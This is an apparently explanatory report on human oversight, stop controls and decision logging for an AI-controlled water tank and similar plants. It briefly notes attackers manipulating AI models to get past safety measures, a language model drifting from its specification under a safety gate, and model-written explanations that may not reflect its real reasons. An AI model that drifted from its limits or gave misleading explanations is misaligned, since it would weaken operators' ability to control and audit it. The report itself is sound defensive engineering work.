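A learned controller gives attackers another way in, because it needs data from many parts of the plant and often a link to a supplier. CISA and its partner agencies warn that attackers can bypass functional safety measures by manipulating AI models, their data and the software that deploys them. The network should block the controller and its supplier from accessing the trip, since neither needs to, though they may receive its level reading over the one-way link. For the worst case, the tank can have a layer with no program to attack, such as the overflow pipe or a float switch that opens the pump's circuit.

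## What does a human in the loop add, and when does it fail?

A person can stop a bad command that has passed every automatic check, because operators know things about a plant that no sensor measures. But people need time to think, and they become less alert when errors are rare. At full inflow, the tank's water can rise faster than an operator can react, so a person is weak protection against an overflow. For slower decisions, such as how high to keep the water from day to day, a person may be the best check available.

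"Human in the loop" covers several arrangements. Under operator approval, a person must accept each command before the plant carries it out. Under operator supervision, commands take effect without approval while a person watches and can take over. In after-the-fact review, people study the records and may change the limits, retrain the controller or switch it off.

| Arrangement | When the person acts | What it can catch | What it misses |
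|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Before the command takes effect | A command that conflicts with something the program doesn't know, such as pipe work downstream | Anything that changes after the approval |
| Supervision | While the command is in force | Faults that develop over many minutes | Faults that develop faster than a person can respond |
| Review | Hours to weeks later | Slow drift, wear, poor service, a safety check that acts too often | The accident that has already happened |

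### How much time the operator has

At full inflow, the water rises from 4.0 m to the 5.0 m operating limit in 167 seconds. Suppose a supervising operator needs 100 seconds to notice an alarm, find the cause and switch off the pump, which takes another 10 seconds to stop. The water rises by 0.006 m/s × 110 s = 0.66 m in that time, so the alarm has to sound at 4.34 m or lower. If the operator is on the phone when it sounds, the water will probably pass the limit.

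The operator has even less time if the learned controller keeps the tank fuller. From 4.8 m, full inflow fills the tank to the limit in 33 seconds. Restricting the inflow to 0.3 m³/s, as engineers might in early trials, extends this to 100 seconds, still 10 seconds too short for the operator to respond. Only the PLC and the independent trip are fast enough at that level. From 4.0 m, the same restriction gives the operator more than eight minutes, so supervision becomes a useful layer of protection.

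Approval also takes time, and the plant's state changes while the operator decides. If approval takes one minute and only the sender's check protects the tank, the level reading is a minute old when the command is sent. The sender can then propose full inflow only up to a level of 2.66 m, as calculated earlier for minute-old data.

Waiting for approval can also delay a command that would prevent an accident. If the pump is at full flow and the learned controller sends a command to slow it, a one-minute wait adds 36 cm of water. The plant should therefore immediately carry out any command that moves the water away from the nearer limit, and require approval only for the others.

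Human review comes too late to prevent an overflow, but it can catch harm that sets off no alarm. At the German research factory, the low supply temperature and the idle heat and power unit were not enough to trigger the fallback, but anyone who compared the records with the targets would have seen both.

### The work of approving everything

Official guidance often recommends a human in the loop, and the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. An owner may therefore choose human approval without working out how much labour it takes.

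The program in the Trane buildings chose 12 values every five minutes, or 144 an hour. If an operator had spent one minute approving each batch, or five seconds per value, one cooling plant would have taken 12 minutes of every hour. Five plants would have taken the whole hour, leaving no time for alarms or phone calls. At one minute per value, a single plant would have needed 144 minutes of approval an hour.

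Waiting in a queue adds to the delay. If five plants send their proposals at the same moment, the operator finishes the first after one minute and the fifth after five, just as the next batch arrives. For a tank at the back of the queue, the sender would need a margin of 0.006 × (300 + 20 + 300 + 10) = 3.78 m, so it could propose full inflow only when the water was below 1.22 m.

Google's operators complained that carrying out recommendations by hand took too much effort. Gamble and Gao give no count of recommendations or hours, so it's unclear how close the operators came to the loads calculated here. An "approve" button would have spared them from entering the settings, but they would still have had to judge whether the settings were right, which is the reason for asking a person.

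A plant can reduce the operator's workload by requiring fewer approvals. The operator might approve a range, such as an inflow of 0.1 to 0.3 m³/s until noon, and only supervise the commands within it. Alternatively, software could refer only unusual commands to the operator. If it referred one round in twenty, five units would produce three requests an hour, and the operator could spend ten minutes on each. But the plant would then depend on the software to identify which commands need attention. The software would not have referred the command that the PLC misread because of the wrong scale factor, since that command looked ordinary.

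For the tank, a reasonable division would be:

| Decision | Human role | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Inflow for the next five minutes, within the PLC's limits | Supervision | Frequent, and the PLC can correct it |
| Raising the usual level from 4.0 to 4.8 m | Approval | Rare, slow, and likely to increase demands on the trip |
| Cutting the flow near 5.0 m, or the power at 5.3 m | None at the time | Too fast for a person |
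| Energy use, wear and the number of PLC corrections | Weekly review | Visible only over many decisions |

### What a person adds

The best argument for approval is that the operator knows things that the tank's learned controller has no input for. For example, a repair crew may have phoned to say that it is working on a pipe, or the fire service may need water in an hour. The operator can also recognise that a sensor reading is implausible, but only with evidence from another source.

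Approval also makes one person responsible for the decision. *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (2023) proposes an assistant that recommends actions to grid operators but leaves the final decision to them, to preserve human control and accountability. This works only if the operator has enough time and information to refuse. An operator with five seconds per setpoint would take the blame for a bad command without much chance to stop it.

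Operators can also learn from a program's advice. Google's operators learned from its recommendations to spread the cooling load across more equipment instead of less. Later, when the program controlled the cooling directly, it surprised them by using winter conditions to produce colder water than normal, which saved energy. An operator seeing that command for the first time might well have refused to approve it. Requiring approval therefore blocks some good commands along with the bad ones, especially when the program has found something new.

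Approving a controller's commands keeps operators informed, but it doesn't teach them to hold a tank level by hand. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation leaves people with the hardest task, taking over when something abnormal happens, while depriving them of the practice they need for it. She suggested that operators control the plant themselves for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that is impossible.

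### Why people approve bad commands

Bainbridge also doubted that people could supervise well. Citing vigilance studies, she wrote that even a highly motivated person can't keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. A person also can't properly check a computer's decisions in real time if the computer decides faster and uses more information than the person does.

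*From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of how people work with AI, describes two opposite errors. In automation bias, people rely uncritically on a system they believe is more capable than they are. In algorithm aversion, they distrust a system even after it has outperformed them. Both can occur in the same control room, since one operator may accept everything while another rejects anything unfamiliar.

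Reviewers' attitudes to AI seem to matter. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) reports a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions while extracting greenhouse gas emissions data from company reports. Their attitudes to AI predicted their performance better than demographic factors did. This was office work with no alarms, so the finding is worth testing among operators but is little evidence of how often they would miss a dangerous command.

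Researchers disagree about how far expertise protects against automation bias. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, concluded from earlier experiments that both experts and beginners show the bias, and that training and instructions can't prevent it. They found that complacency, a failure to monitor automation closely enough, arises when other tasks compete for attention.

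The more recent *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) gives less reason for pessimism. It counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of those nine recruited online workers for tasks in which they had no stake or knowledge, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. Evidence of the bias was much weaker when experts did tasks that matched their own work, as in all four studies that did not find it. The survey suggests that many participants had no incentive to check the AI's advice.

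Plant operators have a stake in the result, which favours the survey's view. But they also have several tasks competing for their attention, as in the conditions Parasuraman and Manzey describe. Even experts may lose much of their incentive to check commands if they frequently approve routine ones.

Suppose one batch of commands in 10,000 is harmful. An operator who reviews 12 batches an hour for one unit would see a harmful one about once every 833 hours on average, or about every 104 eight-hour shifts. If the operator also wrongly rejected one good batch in a hundred, there would be about 100 mistaken rejections for each harmful batch, and the operator would learn that rejecting a command is nearly always wrong.

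A plant could test whether its operators still notice errors by occasionally inserting a bad proposal, which the software blocks even if the operator approves it. If operators approve half of these test proposals, the owner has no basis for assuming that operator review stops nine out of ten bad commands.

### Experiments in a simulated control room

The most relevant controlled experiments come from CISC (Collaborative Intelligence for Safety-Critical systems), a European research project. Participants ran a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol. Some of them used a program that diagnosed faults and recommended responses. Its probabilistic model, built from expert knowledge, chose the procedure, and its reinforcement-learning component suggested exact settings.

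In one test, the automatic control of nitrogen flow into a methanol tank failed. The pressure dropped as a pump drew methanol out, and the participant had to set the nitrogen flow by hand. The probabilistic model recommended 4 to 7 m³/h, and the learned program narrowed this to 5.6. In a second test, the main nitrogen supply failed and the backup started slowly. In the third and hardest test, a cooling fault that nobody could repair from the control room threatened to overheat the reactor and set off many alarms.

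*Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) compared 25 volunteers who had AI advice with 23 who did not. Most were students, many taking a master's in chemical engineering. The volunteers with advice acted faster and performed better overall in the first two tests, but the difference was not significant in the third.

The advice may have reduced participants' situation awareness, their grasp of what the plant was doing and what would happen next. When the researchers questioned participants during the tests, the group with advice scored significantly lower overall, and specifically on monitoring and intervention. Scores on a questionnaire given after each test did not differ significantly. Mietkiewicz and colleagues suggest that people who followed the slower written procedures understood the situation better. The researchers also describe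 the advice as reducing workload, but overall workload scores did not differ significantly between the groups, and only frustration was clearly lower in the group with advice.

In a larger analysis, *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) divided 92 participants equally into four groups and analysed data from 87 of them. The first group had the basic system, and the second had an improved alarm system that filtered out less important alarms. The third also had on-screen procedures, and the fourth had all of this plus the AI advice. Comparing the third and fourth groups separates the effect of the advice from that of the other aids. The analysis included 21 people from each of these two groups.

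| Test | Difficulty | Significant differences with AI advice |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic nitrogen control fails | Low | Faster reaction and recovery, fewer alarms, better overall performance |
| Main nitrogen supply fails | Medium | The same, plus more accurate settings and less serious consequences |
| Reactor may overheat, with a flood of alarms | High | More alarms acknowledged |

In the alarm flood, the improved alarm system seems to have helped more than the AI did. The group with the improved system made significantly fewer errors than the group with the basic one (p = 0.034), whereas adding the AI made no significant difference. This result is fragile, because Amazu and colleagues made 31 comparisons between the two alarm groups, and we would expect one or two to reach significance by chance. Still, an owner who wants better human supervision should probably improve the alarm system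 before buying an AI adviser.

*Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) complicates the result on performance. This third analysis averaged each participant's scores over all the tests and also found faster responses with the AI. But it rated overall performance higher without the AI and found almost no difference in how well the plant recovered. The three papers appear to use many of the same participants, so their agreement on speed is not independent confirmation.

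Abbas and colleagues also tracked where participants looked. During critical alarms, those with the AI looked more at its suggestions than at the written procedures. Some relied on the suggestions alone, some used only the procedures, and some checked one against the other, which is direct evidence that people may examine the same advice differently.

These experiments provide little evidence about approval as a safety check, however, because the researchers treated the program's suggested settings as optimal. They measured how much good advice helps but did not measure how often people reject bad advice. An earlier experiment that Abbas and colleagues cite has a similar gap. A support system cut errors by 25 percent among 32 graduate students identifying procedures for a nuclear plant, but Mietkiewicz and colleagues note that the experiment did not measure situation awareness.

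Human approval suits the power grid better, because operators deal with most congestion in advance. The 2023 grid assistant produces recommendations in less than three seconds and shows the operator how each is likely to affect the grid. The operator confirms one, and the assistant displays the result. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) analyses GridOptions, a tool that also offers several plans for relieving congestion and leaves full control with the operator. Choosing between plans requires more thought than accepting a single number, but takes longer.

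These two works describe tools and do not run controlled tests of whether operators detect bad advice. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* sets out how such a test could work in a replica control room at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States. It seeks participants with substantial experience in contingency analysis, the study of what would happen if a line or generator failed. Using experts would fix the main weakness of the CISC sample. However, pandemic restrictions limited the design to one participant at a time, while real control rooms have teams.

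### Before or after the safety check?

If the operator reviews commands before the safety check, they waste some of their work on commands that the check will reject. The check may also change a command after the operator has approved it. Suppose the water is at 4.0 m and the learned controller requests an inflow of 0.5 m³/s. The operator approves, the check cuts the inflow to 0.367 m³/s, and the record shows approval of a command that the plant never carried out.

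Showing the command only after the check avoids this, but a label such as "passed safety check" may encourage the operator to accept it without thinking. The check does not account for the repair crew downstream. It also used the level at the time of the proposal, and the level may have changed by the time the operator responds.

The safest order is therefore a machine check, then the person, then a second machine check when the command takes effect. For the tank, the sender would do the first machine check and the PLC the second. The operator's screen should show the original request, any correction and its reason, the expected level in five minutes, and how to reverse the command. Timo Lindfors of the IT company Advania told the Finnish trade outlet ETN that AI systems that change industrial networks should likewise present a plan for undoing a change before anyone makes it. Such a plan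 is less useful for the tank, because nobody can undo an overflow.

The CISC adviser automatically checks the learned program's setting before the operator sees it. If the setting falls outside the range from the probabilistic model, the operator sees only the range. This protects a busy operator from a suspect number, but it also hides the discrepancy. If this happens every day, something is wrong with one of the models, and the staff need to know even if the operator doesn't need an alert each time.

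Abbas and colleagues propose going further by having software monitor the operator. A statistical model would use records of the plant, the alarms and the operator's actions to predict whether the operator can handle the situation in time. It could then suggest automating part of the response, or warn of a mistake. This might help during an alarm flood, but the prediction can be wrong. The PLC's limits already cover operators' commands and are a simpler check on human error.

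### Why an approval must expire

A command that passes its safety check can become dangerous while it waits for an operator's approval. For example, at 10:00 the water is at 4.0 m, the inflow is 0.3 m³/s, and the learned controller proposes raising it to 0.35 m³/s. The sender's check passes the command because the predicted level after five minutes is 4.9 m. The operator is busy and doesn't approve it until 10:04, when the water has reached 4.48 m. At that level, the highest safe inflow is only 0.287 m³/s. Five minutes at 0.35 m³/s would take the water to 5.38 m if the trip didn't cut the power at 5.3 m.

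The PLC's rule against data older than 30 seconds would block this command. But it would also block every command that took a minute to approve, which might tempt the staff to relax the rule. Instead, the sender should read the level again after the approval, repeat its check and send the command with the time of the new reading. The PLC then makes the final check as usual.

An approval should also state the conditions under which it holds. In the example, it might cover an inflow of up to 0.35 m³/s during normal filling, while the water is between 3.9 and 4.1 m, until 10:02. The water leaves that range after 50 seconds, so a later click has no effect. The software then requests a new proposal from the controller. Because the operator has approved a maximum, the PLC can reduce the flow a little without new approval. If too little water would also be dangerous, the approval needs a minimum.

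The plant also needs a rule for when nobody answers a proposal. Doing nothing leaves the inflow at 0.3 m³/s, and the water keeps rising. If the proposal expires unanswered, the PLC should switch to the fallback controller rather than keep the old setpoint indefinitely.

### What override and stop must do

"Stop" can mean different things in a plant. Ending learned control switches the tank to the fallback and keeps the water flowing. Stopping the pump prevents an overflow but cuts off the tank's supply. Shutting down the learned controller's program neither switches to the fallback nor stops the pump at first, because the PLC keeps the last setpoint until its watchdog times out. The operator's screen should therefore have separate, clearly labelled controls for ending learned control and for stopping the pump.

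Stopping a program may also fail to cancel commands it has already sent to other systems. Gulf News' *AI's kill switch* gives the example of a payment instruction. It also reports August guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that emergency controls may have to restrict network access and break links between systems, as well as stop the program.

In the tank example, suppose the operator ends learned control at 10:02, while the supervisory software still holds inflows scheduled for 10:05 and 10:10. Deleting the schedule helps, but a copy may already be in a gateway on the way to the PLC. To work reliably, the stop should change the PLC's mode, so that the PLC ignores any setpoint that still arrives from the learned controller. When learned control resumes, the PLC must also reject every command issued before the stop, or an old one could take effect hours later.

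Tsipursky argues that telecoms operators should use a drill to prove that a stop command reaches all of a program's pending tasks (*Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, an opinion piece). They would give the program several harmless simulated changes, withdraw its permission halfway through and check independently whether the queued and delegated tasks have stopped. He also recommends permissions that expire at a set time. He extends the argument to waterworks in *A Water Utility's AI Stop Command Must Reach Every Pending Task*, in Water Online.

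Staff could run the drill on the tank at a safe level, using small changes in inflow. They would queue two commands, end learned control before either was due, and watch the flow meter and the PLC's active setpoint. The learned controller's screen is not enough, since it may show "stopped" while a command is still in the gateway.

Handing over to the fallback normally needs a bumpless transfer, and the fallback must also work. In the Trane experiments, daily switching between controllers would soon have exposed a broken fallback. A plant that runs on learned control all year lacks this regular test. Its staff could test the fallback by running it for an hour each month, and control the level by hand for part of that time to get some of the practice Bainbridge recommended.

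Operators must also feel free to use the override. The Yokkaichi operators phoned to ask whether they could stop the AI, and in a tank with less than three minutes to spare, such a call could use all of that time. The owner should tell operators in writing that they may end learned control without asking anyone, and should not penalise them if a stop proves unnecessary.

Overriding the PLC's safety limit should be harder than taking control back from the learned controller. An operator may have good reason to exceed a limit, for example after a burst main, but a tired operator could also exceed it by mistake. Lindfors notes that in many critical networks a second expert must check a change before anyone makes it. A waterworks could require the same check before anyone overrides a limit during normal operation, and agree in advance on a procedure for night shifts when only one person is on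 duty.

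## What must be logged so that a decision can be audited?

After an incident, investigators use the decision log to trace a command from the sensor readings behind it to its effect on the water flow. No single device has all the information, so the learned controller, the safety checks, the operator's screen and the PLC must each keep part of the log. Each part includes a shared number, such as the command's sequence number, so that investigators can match the entries.

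### From questions to fields

| Question | What to record | Where |
|---|---|---|
| What did the controller see? | Every input as the controller used it, with its time, quality code and whether software filled it in | Learned controller |
| What did it propose? | Output before and after scaling, model version, random seed | Learned controller |
| What did the check decide? | Verdict, margin to every limit, constraint version, any substitute command | Each check, at the sender and in the PLC |
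| Who approved it? | Name, time, the values on the screen, the conditions of the approval | Operator's screen |
| What did the sender transmit? | Raw value, sequence number, sender's identity | Sender |
| What arrived? | Raw and converted value, arrival time, reason for any refusal, active setpoint and its source | PLC |
| What did the actuator do? | Speed signal, drive status, measured flow and level | PLC, with a separate record in the independent safety system |

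The log should record the inputs the controller used, because the plant's archive may not match them. If a level reading arrives late, the controller may base its decision on the previous reading, while the archive later stores the late one under the time it was measured. An investigator who looks only at the archive will then think the controller ignored a rising level.

It also makes sense to log readings from sensors that the controller doesn't use. Luo and colleagues chose 50 of the 176 available measurements for their controller, and the other 126 may help explain a strange decision.

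For every blocked proposal, Rosenthal's distillation gate records the limit that triggered the block, the margins to all nine limits, the rejected targets and the substitute. Margins are just as useful for commands that pass, because a verdict of "pass" doesn't show whether the command was 50 cm or 1 mm inside the limit. The language model began to drift from the specification while its proposals still had positive margins to all nine limits, so a log of only blocked proposals would have left out the start of the drift.

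The constraint version should cover every number that affects the verdict, not just the limits. Partway through the evaluation, Rosenthal kept the limits the same but added a tolerance of one millionth to the gate, because rounding errors made some on-target states count as violations. Anyone could apply the new tolerance to old records because the log held the raw margins and not only the verdicts.

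CISA and its partner agencies advise plants to log AI decisions under an identity separate from those of ordinary users and machines. If the tank's learned controller used an operator's account, the log would attribute the controller's inflow settings, entered every five minutes, to the operator. The identity should stay the same when the model changes, and the log should record the model version in its own field.

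The log can also include the command that the fallback controller would have given. Luo and colleagues regularly compared their program's decisions with those of the rule-based controller. Several times, the rule-based controller had taken actions that the program would also have chosen if its constraints had allowed them.

### An incident with four different flows

At 10:00:00 the water in the tank is at 4.2 m and the inflow is 0.2 m³/s. The sender's check keeps the predicted level at or below 4.8 m, and the PLC stops the pump at 4.89 m. A technician has just replaced the gateway between the sender and the PLC. At 10:03:52 the PLC stops the pump, and the staff want to know why.

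| Record | Inflow (m³/s) | Reason for the difference from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Learned controller: proposed | 0.4 | |
| Sender's check: admitted | 0.3 | The check worked correctly: 4.2 + 6 × (0.3 − 0.2) = 4.8 m |
| PLC: received | 0.375 | The new gateway multiplies flows by 1.25 |
| Flow meter: measured | 0.35 | A partly blocked intake screen holds back the pump, which is running at full speed |

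Only the third row explains the stop. At 0.3 m³/s the water would have reached 4.8 m by the next decision, and the PLC would not have acted. But at 0.35 m³/s the water rose 18 cm a minute and reached 4.89 m after 230 seconds.

If the plant had kept only the logs from the learned controller and the flow meter, the investigator would see a proposal of 0.4 and a flow of 0.35. The investigator might reasonably conclude that the check had cut the command but used a limit of 5.1 m instead of 4.8 m, and someone would then spend days looking for a fault in the check when it had worked correctly.

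The raw values show that the error arose between the sender, which transmitted 0.3 (m³/s), and the PLC, whose register held 375 (litres per second). If the register had held 300 and the PLC had still used 0.375 m³/s, the fault would have been in the PLC's own conversion. A single command can't show whether the gateway multiplies by 1.25 or adds 0.075, but a test command of 0.1 m³/s at a safe level would, because the PLC would receive 0.125 if the gateway multiplies and 0.175 if it adds.

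The PLC's record should reach the archive without passing through the gateway's scaling. A gateway that multiplies values by 1.25 on the way to the PLC may divide them by 1.25 on the way back, and the archive would then wrongly show that the PLC received exactly what the sender sent.

An auditor can use the water level to help check the flow meter. If the meter had read low and the true inflow had been 0.375 m³/s, the water would have risen 21 cm a minute instead of 18, assuming the outflow stayed at 0.2 m³/s. The auditor can also work out from the log that cleaning the intake screen without repairing the gateway would make the problem worse, because the pump could then deliver the full 0.375 m³/s and the water would reach 4.89 m about half a minute sooner.

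### Clocks that disagree

Suppose the PLC stopped the pump at 10:03:52, and an operator heard the alarm and ended learned control at 10:03:55. If the PLC's clock is five seconds fast, its log puts the stop at 10:03:57. In the combined record, the pump stops two seconds after the operator acts, so the operator seems to have caused the stop.

Errors of this size arise easily. A clock that runs 0.005 percent fast gains 4.3 seconds a day and more than two minutes a month. Investigators of the August 2003 blackout in the United States and Canada had to work out the order of thousands of events, which took longer because many recorders were not synchronized to a common time.

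Two devices can measure the difference between their clocks by exchanging a message and a reply. The sender notes when it sends the message (t₁) and when the reply arrives (t₄). The PLC notes, on its own clock, when the message arrives (t₂) and when it replies (t₃). Then

PLC's lead = [(t₂ − t₁) + (t₃ − t₄)] / 2

round trip = (t₄ − t₁) − (t₃ − t₂)

| Event | Clock | Time |
|---|---|---|
| t₁: command leaves | Sender | 10:00:02.000 |
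| t₂: command arrives | PLC | 10:00:07.040 |
| t₃: reply leaves | PLC | 10:00:07.050 |
| t₄: reply arrives | Sender | 10:00:02.070 |

The PLC's clock is ahead by (5.040 + 4.980)/2 = 5.010 seconds. The message and reply spent a total of 0.060 seconds on the network. The formula assumes each direction took half of that, so the result can be wrong by at most 0.030 seconds. If the log includes all four times for every command, investigators can correct the record even if nobody knew about the clock error at the time.

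It is better to prevent clock errors by keeping the computers synchronized. The Network Time Protocol (NTP) does this by repeatedly exchanging timestamps with a time server, and it typically keeps computers on a local network synchronized to within a few milliseconds. The Precision Time Protocol uses timestamps from the network hardware and can reach a microsecond or better. For the tank, accuracy to a tenth of a second is ample. A power grid needs millisecond accuracy, because several breakers may open within a fraction of a second and their order shows which fault came first.

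Even when clocks are synchronised, timestamps can put log entries in the wrong order. If a correction sets a clock back by five seconds, the next entries carry earlier times than those before them. Local time also repeats an hour every autumn in places that use daylight saving. The log should therefore use universal time and number its entries in sequence, so that their order is clear even if the clock is set back.

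### What plants already record

Most large plants have a historian, a database in the supervisory layer that stores measurements over time. Power stations and substations often also have sequence-of-events recorders, which record the time of each change of state, such as a breaker opening, to the nearest millisecond.

A data historian would have recorded the tank's level and flow but probably not why the pump stopped. It has no fields for a rejected proposal, a margin or a model version unless engineers add them. To save space, many historians store a value only when it has changed by more than a set amount, and some record the time the value reached the database instead of the time it was measured. A sequence-of-events recorder would have timed the pump's stop precisely, but it doesn't record flows or the software's decisions.

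Slow sampling can hide an incident altogether. If the tank level were logged every five minutes, the log would show 4.2 m at 10:00. The pump stopped at about 4.9 m, and if it stayed off, the level would have fallen to about 4.6 m by 10:05. The two readings would look like an ordinary filling that never came near the limit.

Rosenthal could not compare how quickly the distillation column recovered with and without the gate, because the program saved data only at five-minute intervals. The saved data also understated the peaks between those points, in one measured example by a factor of about 2.7.

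The simplest solution is to keep the existing recorders and add a decision log that uses the same clock and refers to the same commands. If the PLC stores the active command's sequence number as another measurement, the historian can link every flow and level reading to the decision behind it.

### Hash chains and write-once storage

An operator, a supplier or an intruder may have a reason to change a log after an accident. A hash chain makes such changes visible. It uses a hash function, which turns any data into a short string of fixed length. A change to a single digit produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to find another record that gives the same one. Each entry's hash also covers the hash before it:

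hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, entryₙ)

where H is the hash function. If someone changes the sender's entry from 0.3 to 0.375 to protect the gateway's installer, the hash of that entry no longer matches, and neither does any hash after it.

The hash chain alone doesn't stop someone who controls the whole log from rewriting it. The tank's controller makes 288 decisions a day, and an ordinary laptop could recalculate a day's hashes in well under a second. That person could also delete the last few entries, and the shortened chain would still look valid. The latest hash therefore has to be copied somewhere they can't reach, such as to a regulator or another company. If it is copied every hour, they can rewrite at most the last hour's 12 decisions without detection.

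Write-once storage instead blocks any change to an entry, or its deletion, until a set date. It protects the log from an intruder with an operator's password, but perhaps not from whoever administers the storage or has physical access to it. A plant can use both methods and send its records out over a one-way link. CISA and its partners recommend one-way transfer for data that has to leave the control network, because a permanent inbound connection would give attackers a route into the plant.

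Several groups now promote such methods for AI. The VeritasChain Standards Organization announced a framework that combines hash chains, digital signatures and outside copies, and its founder promises "mathematical proof" in place of logs that people have to trust. The framework's two finished versions cover financial trading and AI-generated content, so the press release offers no evidence from a plant.

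A hash chain can show that nobody has altered an entry since a certain time, but not that the entry was true when the device wrote it. If the level sensor reads 20 cm low, the chain preserves the wrong level. A hacked PLC can record a false inflow of 0.3 m³/s while it runs the pump at full speed, and every hash will match. During the Stuxnet attack, a hash chain would have preserved the false normal readings. A hash chain also can't reveal an event that no device recorded.

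Investigators can test whether a log entry is true only by comparing it with a record from a different source. In the tank incident, the sender's 0.3 and the PLC's 0.375 were both accurate, and the difference between them revealed the fault. The independent safety system's level reading is especially useful for comparison because it comes from its own sensor. The utility should also keep its own copy of all data logged by a supplier's cloud service, because the supplier may be a party to the dispute.

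### Replaying a decision

An investigator replays a decision by feeding the recorded inputs into the same version of the program and checking whether it produces the same command. If it does, the investigator can change one input at a time, for example to see whether the tank's controller would still have proposed 0.4 m³/s if the level had read 4.4 m. This helps to show whether the fault was in the reading or in the policy.

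Safety checks are usually easy to replay. Rosenthal's gate has no learned parts, so an auditor can reproduce any of its decisions with its simulator, list of constraints and tolerance. Recalculating from the logged margins matched the gate's decision every time.

Replaying the learned controller is harder. The program in the Trane buildings had four features that get in the way:

- **Daily retraining.** Yesterday's decision came from networks that the program has since replaced.
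- **Random candidates.** At each decision the program scored up to 100,000 randomly sampled actions. Another sample might not contain the chosen one.
- **Deliberate exploration.** In 5 percent of decisions, about 14 a day, the program picked at random from promising actions in order to learn.
- **An ensemble.** Ten networks contributed to every prediction, so all ten must survive.

Engineers can manage all four if they plan for them. The layer sizes that Luo and colleagues give imply that the ten networks have a little over 8 million parameters in total, which take up about 33 MB at four bytes each. Saving a version every day for a year would take about 12 GB. Storing every candidate would take 9.6 MB per decision, or almost 3 GB a day. The plant can instead regenerate the candidates from the random seed, the number from which the software generates its random choices, which takes only a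 few bytes to store. This works only with the same software version, so the plant has to keep that too.

The log should mark which decisions were exploratory. Otherwise an investigator may spend a long time looking for the reason behind a choice that was partly random.

Even if everything is preserved, a different processor may round numbers differently. If two candidate actions have almost equal scores, a tiny difference can change which one the controller selects. Investigators should therefore compare the scores as well as the final command.

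Decisions made by a language model on someone else's server are the hardest to audit. Rosenthal fixed the model, the provider, the settings and the random seeds, but two runs with the same seed still did not give identical results. In one set of trials at two operating points, the gate blocked the model 48 times, and 7 of those blocks rejected the model's own attempts to return to the specification. In a repeat under the same conditions, the gate blocked the model 47 times and never rejected such an attempt. An investigator who had only the second set would conclude that the problem didn't exist.

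The provider may not run the model as requested. Rosenthal's requests specified that the model's step-by-step reasoning be switched off, but the provider's software ignored the setting and the replies still contained it. A log of only the requested settings would have been wrong about how the model ran, so the plant must also keep the complete reply and whatever the provider reports about how it ran the model.

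Rosenthal used models with published weights, which a plant can download and run itself. The provider of a closed model may update it without notice or withdraw the version that made the decision, which makes replay impossible. The utility can partly protect itself by requiring the provider to keep old versions available, or by choosing a model it can store.

Language models can also generate a written reason for each command. In several of Rosenthal's runs, this text described how the model was lowering its target to follow the disturbed column, which helped to explain the failure. Written reasons can help auditors decide what to investigate, but they may have little to do with why the model chose a particular number. CISA and its partners consider it an open question whether tools for explaining AI decisions are adequate for operational technology.

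Even if replay fails, the other records still show where in the command path a fault occurred. In the tank incident, nobody needed to rerun the learned controller to find the gateway's error.

### How much to store, and for how long

The program in the Trane buildings had 50 inputs, 12 actions and 25 predictions, or 87 values per decision. At 8 bytes each and 288 decisions a day, this comes to

87 × 8 × 288 ≈ 200,000 bytes, or 200 kB a day

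A year takes 73 MB, so there is no reason to discard any of it. Measurements at the PLC's speed need far more room. For 100 signals recorded ten times a second, the figure is

100 × 8 × 10 × 86,400 ≈ 690 million bytes, or 690 MB a day

Logging 8,000 bytes a second produces 252 GB a year, or twice that if every value carries its own 8-byte timestamp. One site can store that much cheaply, but a utility with 500 such sites would collect 126 TB a year. Sending the data may be harder than storing it, because one site's data would fill a 64 kbit/s radio link. Remote sites should therefore keep the full-rate data locally and send only a summary.

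A reasonable plan for a site with 100 signals might be:

| Data | Size | How long to keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Decision log | 200 kB a day | As long as the plant uses learned control, and some years after |
| Model versions | 33 MB each | As long as the decisions they made |
| All signals, ten times a second | 690 MB a day | 30 days, about 21 GB |
| Minimum, maximum and average of each signal per minute | 3.5 MB a day | Several years |
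| Full-rate data from 10 minutes before to 5 minutes after an incident | 7.2 MB per incident | With the incident's file |

The minimum and maximum matter because an average hides short peaks. The logging system should automatically save the full-rate data whenever there is a trip, a rejected command, a switch to the fallback or a difference between the sent and received values, since staff may not notice an incident until the 30 days have passed.

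How long to keep the full-rate data depends on how quickly staff find faults. Thirty days is ample if they review the records weekly, but if they review them only quarterly, the data needs to be kept for more than three months. The law may also set a minimum.

### When logging fails

Logging must never delay control. If the PLC had to write each entry to a distant database before it could adjust the pump, a full disk at head office could cause an overflow. The PLC should write to a reserved part of its own memory, which takes almost no time, and a separate program should copy the entries to permanent storage. If the log grows by 8,000 bytes a second, 16 MB of memory can hold about 33 minutes of entries while copying is interrupted.

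When its memory fills up, the PLC should discard the routine full-rate measurements first and keep commands, verdicts and trips. If the entries are numbered, investigators can tell how many are missing and from what period.

The sender should also record each command before transmitting it. If its computer then crashes, the log will contain a command that may not have been sent, and the PLC's record can show whether it was. If the sender recorded commands only after transmitting them, a crash could leave the pump running on a command that is missing from the sender's log.

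The plant can run safely during a long logging failure, since the PLC's check and the trip don't depend on the log. But nobody could later explain what the learned controller did, and an intruder might have disabled the log on purpose. For the tank, the best response is to raise an alarm at once and switch from learned control to the fallback if logging has not resumed by the time the memory is full. The pump should keep running, because a logging failure doesn't justify cutting off the water.

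### The standard for AI logging

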